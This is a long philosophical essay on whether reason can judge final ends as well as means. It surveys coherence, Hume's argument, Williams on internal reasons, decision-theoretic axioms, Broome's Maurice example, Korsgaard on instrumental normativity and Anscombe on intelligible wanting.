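# Can the goals of an instrumentally rational agent be judged reasonable or unreasonable?

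## What is being judged when a goal, and not a plan, is called reasonable?

Practical reason is people's capacity to decide what to do by reflecting on it. Few deny that reason can find fault with a plan, either because the plan will not work or because it conflicts with something else the planner intends. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reason can also find fault with the goal behind the plan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, the issue is whether the norms of practical reason give people any resources for criticising their ends, or are "exclusively instrumental".

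The hard cases are agents who do nothing wrong as planners. One example is a scholar who lets his child go hungry so that he can spend the grocery money on manuscripts. He gets the manuscripts, his beliefs and intentions fit together, and anyone can see what he likes about scholarship. Most people would still call what he does unreasonable, but it is not obvious what that adds to calling him selfish, or whether he is also making some kind of mistake. The puzzle is starker for a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, a stock example in debates about artificial intelligence, because it may have no other concern that conflicts with making paperclips.

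### Ends, means and coherence

A *final end* (or final goal) is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental end* is something the agent pursues because it leads to another end. A woman saves money to buy a train ticket, buys the ticket to visit her sister, and visits her sister because she enjoys her company. She has no further purpose in seeking that company, so it is her final end. An activity can be both kinds of end, as when a person runs for her health and also because she likes running.

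"Means" covers more than tools and causes. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata because it is part of the sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it because it meets a precondition. So people who seem to be choosing an end are sometimes choosing a means. A man who wants a pleasant retirement and decides to spend it growing vegetables has chosen a means that is part of his end rather than a cause of it.

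*Instrumental rationality* is taking effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to stop smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers. Because the definition doesn't restrict the ends, a poisoner who checks the dose is as instrumentally rational as a pharmacist who does.

Suppose, though, that a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes the tonic with petrol from a bottle that she believes contains gin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality uses this case to distinguish the effectiveness of means from the fit between attitudes. Her means are worse than useless, but her desire, belief and intention fit one another perfectly. This fit, which philosophers call *coherence* or structural rationality, does not depend on the world as the effectiveness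 of means does.

An agent is means-end incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. She must believe the means is necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there is not incoherent if she declines to fly, since she may prefer to go by sea.

Coherence concerns how attitudes fit together, so an observer can recognize incoherence without judging whether any single attitude is a good one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, imagine a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he can't sensibly keep both. Similarly, people who disagree about whether an end is worth pursuing can agree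 that somebody who intends it but refuses to take the necessary means has gone wrong.

Preferences can also fail to cohere. A traveller might prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. She holds a ticket to the city and pays a small sum to swap it for the mountains, another to swap that for the sea, and a third to swap that for the city. She now has her original ticket and less money, and her preferences give her reason to start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that many philosophers think the pump only reveals her irrationality, and that losing money isn't what makes her irrational; most people with circular preferences will never meet anyone in a position to exploit them. On either view, we can see the problem with her preferences without knowing whether the sea is nicer than the mountains.

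The same neutrality limits how far a critic can use coherence to judge goals. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to do it. On one common reading of the coherence requirement, she can resolve the conflict between these attitudes by dropping the belief or by forming the intention, and coherence gives no ground for choosing between them. Anyone who thinks that only one of these options is acceptable is relying on something other than coherence.

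### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

On most accounts, that something is the reasons Ava has. The word "reason" has two senses. An explaining reason helps to account for what an agent did. A justifying (or normative) reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. But if she acted to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that aim explains why she introduced the tax but does not justify it.

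Sometimes an action can be explained but not justified at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and an acquaintance has persuaded him of a superstition that makes this look like an efficient way to destroy them. His hatred and the superstition explain everything he does, but the entry finds no reasons that would justify it.

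A pursuit is *intelligible* when one can see what the agent finds worthwhile in it, so that "what for?" has an answer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* offers taking an aspirin for a headache as about as clear a case of intelligible action as there could be. An intelligible pursuit need not be justified, but it needs more than a causal explanation. A fever can explain why a man is shouting without revealing anything he sees in shouting.

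Justifying reasons also compete. A joke's humor is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment it will cause someone in the room is a reason not to. If the second outweighs the first, one ought to keep quiet. If neither outweighs the other, one may tell the joke but need not.

A pursuit is *reasonable* when it has no defect in how it responds to the reasons that bear on it. This wording is close to an idea from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian central to the natural law tradition, which grounds right action in goods such as life and knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) reads him, an act is right, or reasonable, when it is in no way defective as an action. This standard is strict, because a single defect spoils the act, but also permissive, because several options may be free of defects. The essay *Natural Law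 Ethics* makes this point about moral norms, which do not always leave only one fully reasonable option.

The philosopher Mark Murphy builds his theory around the difference between these last two notions. His *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001) has one chapter on the reasons that make action intelligible and another on the principles that make choice reasonable. A robber who kills for money shows why a natural law theorist wants both notions. His act has a point, because the money will buy him things that really are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on natural law accordingly counts such an act as "minimally rational", though that description is not a defence of it.

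### Four questions about one pursuit

We can ask four things about any pursuit: whether the means are effective, whether the agent's attitudes cohere, whether the pursuit is intelligible, and whether it is reasonable. We can add two examples to the earlier ones of the scholar, the traveller and the paperclip machine. A gardener waters his cacti every day because he thinks it will make them thrive. A man carefully and successfully collects dust in jars, but has no answer when people ask him why.

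| Agent | Means effective? | Attitudes coherent? | Pursuit intelligible? | Pursuit reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Traveller with circular preferences | For each swap, yes | No | For each swap, yes | Open |
| Dust collector | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Scholar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Paperclip machine | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |

The last column is nearly empty, and for a different reason in each row.

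Whether the gardener is unreasonable depends on whether a fact can count against someone who has no access to it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a woman who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. There is a decisive reason for her not to eat it, but she isn't irrational if she does. The gardener neglected a reason within his reach if he owned a book on cacti and never opened it, but he was just unlucky if every expert he could consult recommended daily watering.

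The traveller's case depends on a dispute about incoherence. Some philosophers hold that an agent with incoherent attitudes must have failed to respond to her reasons somewhere, since reasons could never support the whole set together. Critics reply with everyday cases. Suppose a man's reasons permit him either to go to the supermarket or to stay at home, and he can get there only by bicycle. He intends to go, knows he must cycle, and doesn't intend to cycle. Each attitude is permissible on its own, but the combination is incoherent. If the critics are right, the traveller certainly has a fault, but it may not be unreasonableness.

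Whether the dust collector has reason to pursue his goal depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, wanting the dust can by itself give him reason to collect it, and that reason is decisive if nothing he cares about more stands in the way. On a value-based theory, he has a reason only if having the dust is worthwhile in some way. The desire-based answer is easier to accept because he is harmless. It is harder to accept in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, in which a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button would be coherent and effective. Desire-based theories imply that the madman ought to intend to press it, and value-based theories presumably do not.

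The scholar's entry records what most people would say about him, and it is the least secure "not" in the table. A follower of David Hume can agree that the scholar is a terrible father but deny that he is unreasonable. It is unclear whether the machine finds anything worthwhile or merely produces paperclips, and whether the reasons that apply to human beings also apply to it. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, does not settle what belongs in either cell.

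### The end, the pursuit and the agent

People who call someone's goal unreasonable are often speaking carelessly, and are really objecting to how he pursues it or to him. Hardly anyone objects to the scholar's goal of knowledge, but they may object to how far he takes the pursuit, what he sacrifices for it, and what it shuts out. A judgement of a person can also differ from a judgement of what the person does. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce an excellent tax. The opposite happens in an example of Judith Thomson's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on reasons for action. Someone comes home and flips a light switch, and by an unforeseeable coincidence this causes a flash of lightning next door that badly burns a neighbour. There was a strong reason not to flip the switch, but flipping it doesn't reflect badly on the person.

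Aquinas's examples of defective acts fall roughly along these lines. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article's example, someone seeks friendship with God for the sake of mere bodily survival. Both are goods, but the act wrongly makes the greater serve the lesser. An act can also go wrong through its circumstances, as when someone professes a belief at an unsuitable moment, or through an intention directed against a good, as in murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy* also distinguishes achieving intelligible goods from being of good character and living a life that is, as a whole, a reasonable response to one's opportunities. Murphy likewise has separate principles for plans of action and for agents.

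The line between an end and its pursuit is not firm, because it depends on how the end is described. If the machine's end is "paperclips", the end is innocent and the lack of any limit belongs to the pursuit. If its end is "as many paperclips as possible, whatever else happens", the excess is part of the end. The scholar could redescribe his end in the same way. This doesn't make the distinction useless, but a critic has to say what she is rejecting. She may think that there is no reason to want the thing at all, or only that there is no reason to want this much of it when getting it means sacrificing other things. The first objection applies to dust, and the second to paperclips, which are useful in modest numbers.

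### "Reasonable" towards others, and second-order principles

A second sense of "reasonable" has been common in moral and political philosophy since W. M. Sibley and John Rawls, and is important in T. M. Scanlon's work. People are *reasonable towards others* when they are willing to limit their aims by terms that other people could accept. A hermit who ruins his health for a stamp collection may be reasonable in this sense, because he asks nothing of anyone, but unreasonable in the wider sense, because he neglects weighty reasons of his own. It is much harder to say whether someone can be unreasonable towards others without being unreasonable in the wider sense. That depends on whether other people's interests always give an agent reasons, even if the agent does not care about them. Here, "reasonable" has the wider sense unless the words "towards others" appear.

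Judging a pursuit in the wider sense seems to take more than a list of goods. Suppose a teacher has one free hour and two pupils who both need help, and she gives the whole hour to one of them because she likes his name. Helping either pupil is good, so a list of goods provides no basis for criticising her choice. But she has breached a principle such as "do not favour one person over another without a ground". *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* quotes a version from the legal philosopher John Finnis, "show no arbitrary preferences amongst persons", which is one of his nine principles of practical reasonableness.

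This is a *second-order principle*, which governs how an agent may rank, combine, neglect or act against the goods and reasons already in play, without specifying a further good to pursue. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as acting "without a ground". If one pupil had had an exam the next morning, the teacher could have given him the hour without breaching the principle, so applying it requires a view about which differences between people matter. A second-order principle also differs from a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. A smoker who wishes that he did not want cigarettes has a second-order desire, perhaps a sensible one, but he could have it without accepting any principle about how much of his health he may trade for pleasure.

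## Why have philosophers held that reason judges only the means?

Instrumentalists hold that a person's ends come from what she wants or cares about, and that only the way she pursues them can be criticised as unreasonable. They deny that reason supplies principles such as "do not favour one person over another without a ground", which a critic could use to object to a person's pursuit even if she cares nothing for the principle.

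This view appeals partly because it assumes so little. Calling an end unreasonable, whatever people want, seems to require values or norms that exist independently of human psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason notes the doubt that a scientific picture of the world has room for them. Judging that a plan will not work requires only facts about causes and effects. Desire-based theories also explain some reasons naturally. If one person loves dancing and another hates it, the first has a reason to go to the dance that the second lacks, and this seems to be just because they like different things. Critics such as Scanlon reply that the desire may not be what ultimately explains the reason. Even so, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Slaves of the Passions*, Mark Schroeder's defence of a Humean theory, describes the Humean account as the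 one that everybody has to argue against before moving on to their own.

### Hume's argument

The classic argument comes from David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion. "Passion" covers all desires and emotions, including mild ones. Hume was attacking the idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that virtue means letting reason win. Mattey, in a commentary with the same title as Hume's section, traces that idea back at least as far as Plato.

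Hume distinguishes two kinds of reasoning. The first concerns relations between ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant uses it to add up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The second concerns causes and effects. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we want it or shrink from it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we believe will bring that thing about. Reasoning can redirect the feeling by discovering these connections. But learning that one thing causes another will not move somebody who is indifferent to both.

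Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse to act. If reason could supply that contrary impulse, it could also produce an action by itself, and Hume has just argued that it cannot. What people call a struggle between reason and passion must therefore be a struggle between passions. It doesn't feel that way, he argues, because calm desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. A father who keeps his temper for his children's sake may think that reason has restrained his anger, when his kindness to them has restrained it.

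In a separate argument, Hume holds that something can conflict with reason only if it misrepresents the world. He thinks passions do not represent anything, so they cannot conflict with reason. His anger, for example, no more refers to another object than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall.

This leaves two cases in which someone can call a passion unreasonable. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, like a child's fear of a monster under the bed. Or a person acting on the passion may choose means that won't achieve his end, because he is wrong about causes and effects. Even in these cases, Hume adds, the fault strictly lies in the judgement. The passion gives way once the person sees the mistake, as when he stops longing for a fruit because he learns that it isn't delicious after all. If there is no such mistake, the passion is not unreasonable.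 So it is not contrary to reason, Hume says, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater.

The last of these examples excludes prudence, as well as morality, from the demands of reason. Hume's two exceptions also cover less than modern instrumentalists usually want. A man who knows which means would work but doesn't take them has made no false judgement, so neither exception applies to him. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions the possibility that the historical Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason, including the instrumental kind.

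The argument from truth looks like the weaker of the two. Suppose a man is terrified of a spider he knows to be harmless. Many people would call his fear irrational, even though it doesn't depend on a false belief, as Hume would require. If they are right, an attitude can conflict with reasons without misrepresenting the world, and perhaps desires can too. Hume could answer that the fear is merely useless and unpleasant. The argument from motivation is harder to escape, because anyone who rejects it must explain how a reason could motivate somebody who cares about nothing it appeals to.

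### Williams on what deliberation can reach

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), rebuilt this argument without Hume's theory of the passions. He distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the "internal" reading, the claim is false unless the action would serve one of the person's motives. On the "external" reading, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams argues that external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

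Williams takes his main example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and none of his other motives would lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim on learning this, so they must mean that he has an external reason, one that does not depend on his motives.

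Williams argues that because people sometimes act for reasons, a reason must be able to help explain what somebody does. Owen's external reason to enlist could not by itself explain his enlisting, since he was supposed to have it even when he had no inclination to enlist. His *believing* that he has the reason might explain it, but coming to believe it would give him a new motive, and his family must explain how. A stirring speech could give him both the belief and the motive without showing that his family were right. They need him to change his mind because he is thinking about the matter correctly. They must therefore be claiming, roughly, that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would become motivated to enlist, whatever motives he started with. Williams sees no way for that to be true, because deliberation has to start from some motive, and if one of Owen's motives did lead rationally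 to enlisting, he already had an internal reason to enlist.

Saying that every rational agent wants to do whatever he has reason to do does not help either. That desire would move Owen only after he believed that he had a reason to enlist, and the family still have not explained what he would be believing.

Much now depends on what counts as deliberation, which Williams defines broadly. He corrects for false beliefs, so someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol. Someone deliberating can look for the most convenient or pleasant way to satisfy a desire, arrange their time to satisfy several, or decide which of two conflicting concerns matters more to them. They can work out what would make for an entertaining evening, or imagine something vividly enough to start or stop wanting it. Their starting motives may include loyalties, emotional reactions, habits of evaluation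 and long-term projects, and need not be selfish.

The claim that reason judges only the means does not fit Williams's view very well. He denies that discovering a causal means to an end is in itself practical reasoning. He also holds that a person can gain or lose ends by reasoning, as long as she reasons from things she already cares about.

This makes it hard to establish that any actual person lacks a given reason. When we tell a man that he has reason to take medicine he needs, and he insists that he doesn't care about his health, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. The scholar who spends the grocery money on manuscripts probably has some affection for his child, and deliberation could work on that. But if the patient really does not care, and no deliberation would change this, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take the medicine. Williams would also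 let us call a scholar without affection for his child cruel or selfish. But he thinks it "is bluff" to call such a man irrational as well, once we have given up any claim about the man's own motives.

Externalists reply that Williams assumes what he needs to prove. People revise their beliefs when they see evidence, and nobody thinks they need a prior desire to reason from. If intentions respond to judgements about reasons in a similar way, as Scanlon holds, Owen could acquire a motive by recognising a reason. Williams answers that the burden of proof is on the externalist. He thinks someone who accuses another person of irrationality ought to be able to say which rational process that person failed to carry out, and that "seeing that there is a reason" doesn't describe one.

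Other critics accept Williams's demand for a sound route from existing motives but question what makes a route sound. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers whether internalism might fail on its own terms because it relies on the notion of a sound route. Williams admits that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and he regards the resulting vagueness as a merit of his theory. But to judge whether Owen's refusal is reasonable, a critic needs to know whether a conversion would count as a sound route. If it would, there are very few reasons that a person could not have. If not, some standard excludes it, and that standard presumably applies to Owen whether or not he cares about it. Philosophers also disagree about what Williams's argument is. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Finlay describes four versions of the standard reading,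 finds weaknesses in all of them, and proposes a different reading.

### Why utility theory is silent about content

Decision theory seems to offer a more exact instrumentalism that doesn't require an account of sound deliberation. It takes all of an agent's ends together. A woman's desire for leisure may have to give way to her professional ambitions, for instance, but only because she cares more about the ambitions.

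The theory starts from an agent's preferences among outcomes, and among gambles that have outcomes as prizes. Its axioms are conditions on the pattern of these preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Standard versions add conditions on gambles, such as that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 50 per cent chance of A to a 50 per cent chance of B, if the gambles are otherwise the same. Mathematicians have proved that whenever preferences satisfy the full set of axioms, we can assign each outcome *x* a number *u(x)* so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

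*EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)*

Here *p₁* is the probability of outcome *x₁*, and so on. Mamou (2018) writes in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that such an agent acts *as if* she were maximising expected utility. She need not have any quantity in mind, and the utilities do not measure pleasure or benefit.

We can assign utilities to Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Let D be the destruction of the world with his finger intact, F a scratched finger in a world that survives, and B both misfortunes together. He prefers D to F and F to B. Suppose he is indifferent between F for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of D and a 70 per cent chance of B. If we set *u*(D) at 1 and *u*(B) at 0, *u*(F) must be 0.3, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0. His neighbour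 prefers F to D and D to B, and is indifferent between D for certain and a 30 per cent chance of F with B otherwise. Her utilities are the same as his, with D and F swapped.

Both sets of preferences satisfy the axioms, and the mathematics gives no reason to favour the neighbour's. We can't criticise the man for assigning too much utility to the end of the world, because we derived that number from his preferences. An imagined agent with bizarre but perfectly consistent values, whom philosophers call an ideally coherent eccentric, would also satisfy the axioms.

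Decision theory can still criticise people if they can violate its axioms. But some theorists treat whatever a person does as revealing what she prefers. On that interpretation, almost any behaviour counts as maximising something, so people can hardly violate the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that an "ought" nobody could violate is not really an "ought". If decision theory is to guide people, its axioms must therefore rule something out.

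### Maurice's holiday

John Broome argues in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that a Humean is not entitled to that assumption. He uses "Humean" to mean someone who believes that no single preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences, such as circular ones, are irrational. The moderate view appeals to anyone who wants to criticise the traveller who pays to go round in circles but doesn't want to judge the merits of the sea.

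Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Offered Rome or a mountaineering trip, Maurice prefers Rome. Offered Rome or staying at home, he prefers home. Offered mountaineering or home, he prefers mountaineering. If we write > for "is preferred to", his preferences are:

*home > Rome > mountaineering > home*

That is a cycle, so he seems to violate transitivity. But Maurice has an explanation. In Mamou's retelling, he thinks it would look cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and nobody would think him a coward for staying at home when the alternative was Rome. So "home" was a poor description, because it covered two outcomes that differ in a way he cares about. If we separate them, his preferences form a consistent ranking:

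*home when he could have gone to Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when he could have gone mountaineering*

Redescription of this kind is often legitimate. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he takes the small one, since his host will get whatever he leaves. Taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host the small one, but not when the alternative is an orange, so these are different outcomes and the guest's choices are consistent.

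But anybody can do this with any choices. Suppose we always include the rejected alternative in the description of an outcome. Maurice's three choices now involve six outcomes: home-not-Rome over Rome-not-home, Rome-not-mountains over mountains-not-Rome, and mountains-not-home over home-not-mountains. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as "A over B" and "B over C" share B. No two of Maurice's preferences now share one, so they can't violate transitivity, and the same would be true if he had chosen the other way every time. *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin, 2001) opens with the king from *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed and therefore orders the prince to yawn when the prince can't stop yawning. A consistency axiom that lets us redescribe outcomes without limit has about as little authority as that king, because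 any choices would satisfy it.

Broome concludes that some differences between outcomes must be rationally irrelevant. One possibility is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to allow finer descriptions but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about them makes a preference rational. The fear of looking like a coward might pass either test, but if Maurice could cite only the colour of the mountaineering brochure, he would presumably fail. However, anyone who says that a brochure's colour is no ground for a preference is calling a preference irrational because of its content, and a Humean who says this stops being a Humean. If she refuses to say it, Broome argues, she must take the extreme view that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", which are preferences between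 options that a person could actually face.

James Dreier has replied on the moderate's behalf that Maurice's own concerns can settle whether the two ways of staying at home differ. We can ask Maurice how he ranks mountaineering against staying at home when the alternative was Rome. He could never face this choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering. But he can still have a preference about it. If he prefers staying at home in that case to mountaineering, he does distinguish the two ways of staying at home. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it and doesn't care which alternative he is rejecting, his preferences are irrational after all.

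Mamou finds this test unreliable. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice, but does so because a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as defensible, but she would fail Dreier's test because she has no special feeling about turning down mountains. This objection counts more against the question Dreier asks than against his idea, since we could ask Mauricette about Rome instead. Mamou, however, thinks it implausible to make people compare every such imaginary pair before we accept their descriptions. He defends the moderate by arguing that decision theory has always taken the description of the options as an input. The description should contain everything relevant *to the agent*, and the axioms apply after that. On this account, some redescriptions are wrong because they misreport what Maurice cares about, and we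 need no rational principle about what he ought to care about.

This seems to save the moderate Humean from the charge that her axioms are empty, but it also means that someone who sincerely cared about the colour of brochures could avoid the charge of inconsistency, as could a person with enough strange concerns to explain every cycle in their preferences. Nor can a critic show that the traveller is inconsistent from her choices alone. He has to know that "the city" is the same thing to her whether she gives up the mountains or the sea for it.

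### Why take the means?

Broome's argument does not challenge the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which is the one instrumentalists are most sure of. Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observes that most philosophers consider this requirement uncontroversial and ask only whether reason demands anything more, such as prudence or morality. She asks where the requirement gets its authority, and argues that it cannot be the only requirement of reason.

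Part of her case is that Humeans cannot explain how the requirement guides anyone. Suppose a man says he wants to keep his teeth but never books a dentist's appointment. If his end is whatever he is most strongly moved to pursue, his behaviour shows that his real end was to avoid the drill, and he has taken effective means to it. On this account he has not gone wrong, and it is hard to see how he ever could. To say that he has failed, we need to think of him as still having the end of keeping his teeth even while a stronger desire leads him to avoid the dentist. A natural way to describe this is to say that he still regards the end as worth pursuing.

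Defenders of this view must also explain why we should take the means to our ends. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose case Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt, imagines that Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. If Jo's intention gave her a reason to use the cleaver, she could create reasons for atrocities just by deciding to commit them. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and most of them find it implausible. But if Jo has no reason to kill Jay, it is unclear why needing a cleaver to do it should count in favour of picking one up. Korsgaard concludes that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends.

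Korsgaard thinks it isn't enough to assert, as some rationalists do, that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, because this doesn't explain how the requirement could motivate anyone. She bases the authority of both instrumental and moral reason on the agent's autonomy, and in later work she argues that being an agent at all commits people to such principles. Jean Hampton raised a related problem for Humeans. The requirement to take the means is supposed to apply to people whether or not they want to comply with it, so a Humean who accepts it but rejects every other norm that is independent of desire seems to be making an exception.

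Instrumentalists can use a reply that Darwall devised for a different purpose. In attacking the view that all reasons depend on desires, he suggested that Jo could be incoherent without failing to respond to any reason. On the version of this reply that is now common, the requirement forbids only means-end incoherence. Jo can avoid that by giving up the murder, so the requirement gives her no reason to reach for the cleaver. Like other demands of coherence, it treats good and bad ends alike. A surgeon who intends to operate but won't pick up a scalpel is incoherent in the same way as Jo. If this is correct, the requirement can apply to someone who has no reason to pursue her end, and Korsgaard's conclusion does not follow.

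One problem with this reply is that people may ask what reason they have to comply with a requirement that does not come from reasons. Niko Kolodny has argued that they have none. If he is right, calling somebody incoherent would describe how her attitudes fit together without giving her any reason to change them.

A bolder Humean can give up the requirement. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, argues that a genuine instrumental norm must be one that people can reasonably be expected to comply with and that they can also violate. He thinks some interpretations pass the first test and others pass the second, but none passes both. If there is no such norm, opponents can't use it to argue that there must be other norms independent of desire. But a Humean who gives up the requirement also loses the standard by which instrumentalists hoped to criticise the man with bad teeth. She is left with the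 claim that desires give people reasons, and she must then explain why Jo's desire doesn't give Jo a reason to use the cleaver, or accept that it does.

Even if Korsgaard's argument is sound, a Humean need not accept standards for ends and can instead conclude that reason requires less than people think. The argument also leaves open what those standards would be. They could be as weak as requiring that an end have something worthwhile about it.

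### Is there a separate instrumental requirement?

Some philosophers with little sympathy for Hume also doubt that taking the means is a separate demand of reason. Benjamin Kiesewetter, among others, traces all incoherence to a failure to respond to reasons, so he thinks this apparent demand is the effect of reasons that people already have. On this view, Jo's mistake is probably that she intends to kill Jay, and she may be right not to intend to use a cleaver. The view explains why irrationality is a serious criticism, since it always indicates a failure to respond to some reason. Its main difficulty is still the man who won't cycle to the supermarket, because his reasons seem to permit each of his attitudes.

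Kiesewetter's account would end the special status of means, but it doesn't settle whether reason can judge ends. A Humean could accept that coherence is a by-product of responding to reasons and still hold that all reasons come from desires. She would then have to treat Jo's case as before.

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, accepts that rationality involves a structure among attitudes but denies that the structure is instrumental. He uses "means" more strictly than philosophers who count playing one measure as a means to playing a sonata. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, not a means to it. Buying the blocks, according to Sylvan, is a precondition rather than a means. When someone knocks before entering a friend's room, respecting her privacy consists in knocking, and the person needn't be trying to bring about a state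 of affairs called "respect for privacy". Sylvan thinks few ordinary actions are left for an instrumental principle to explain once parts, preconditions and cases like the knock are set aside.

An instrumentalist can answer that this dispute is largely about the word "means". If the builder intends to finish the house, believes that he must lay another block to do so, and doesn't intend to lay it, something has gone wrong whether laying the block is a means to finishing the house or a part of finishing it. Sylvan agrees but disputes the explanation. He thinks that laying the block makes sense as part of something the builder values, rather than as a way of producing a result.

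He also argues that people who treat their own actions as mere means are alienated from them. One of his examples is a factory worker who works only for the incentives. She has to manipulate herself into acting, and her movements begin to resemble a puppet's. Sylvan infers that rationality could not require people to relate to their actions in this way. That inference is doubtful, though his description of the worker may be accurate. If she needs the wages to feed her family, she would be foolish to stay at home, and the bleakness of the job seems to be a fault in her circumstances rather than in her reasoning. Sylvan could reply that her reasoning is sound because she works for the sake of her family.

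Sylvan thinks "in order to" is less fundamental than "for the sake of". Whenever a man goes to the fridge in order to get milk, he also goes for the sake of getting milk. But people can also act for the sake of things they are not trying to produce, such as a friend or the law. Sylvan adds that an "in order to" explanation is tolerable only if we assume the man values something beyond the errand. Instrumentalists can accept this, since they too think a chain of means has to stop at a final end. They disagree with their critics about whether wanting that end is enough to give someone a reason to pursue it. Sylvan says his paper is not directed against Humean theories of reasons.

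## What makes the pursuit of a goal intelligible?

If someone keeps asking a woman why she is doing something, a strict Humean will accept "I just want it" as her final answer, whatever "it" is. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought this answer can leave the questioner unable to understand why she is pursuing it.

### The saucer of mud

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, approaches action through the questions people ask about it. In one example, a man is moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to fill a house's water supply, and filling it with poisoned water to kill the members of a government who live there. Each of these answers to the question "why?" describes the same action in a wider setting. The man also hopes that the deaths will lead to a utopia, but he has no idea how. As Millgram (2026) explains in *The Intention of Intention*, Anscombe therefore doesn't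 count bringing about utopia as something the man is doing. Millgram suggests that utopia is instead part of what the man finds attractive about the enterprise.

Millgram illustrates this kind of answer with a man standing in a row of people at an amusement park. He is waiting in line to get a ticket to ride the roller coaster, because roller coasters are fun. By answering "It's fun", he explains what is good about the ride rather than naming another thing he will do after it. Anscombe calls such an answer a *desirability characterisation*. Someone who then asks why anybody would want to have fun hasn't understood the conversation, but he could sensibly ask what is fun about roller coasters and might learn something from the reply.

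Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. Anscombe thought that a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. The mud might be a symbol, or it might delight him, or he might want something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion of this kind, the listener no longer knows what he means by "want". The same applies to the man who collects dust in jars.

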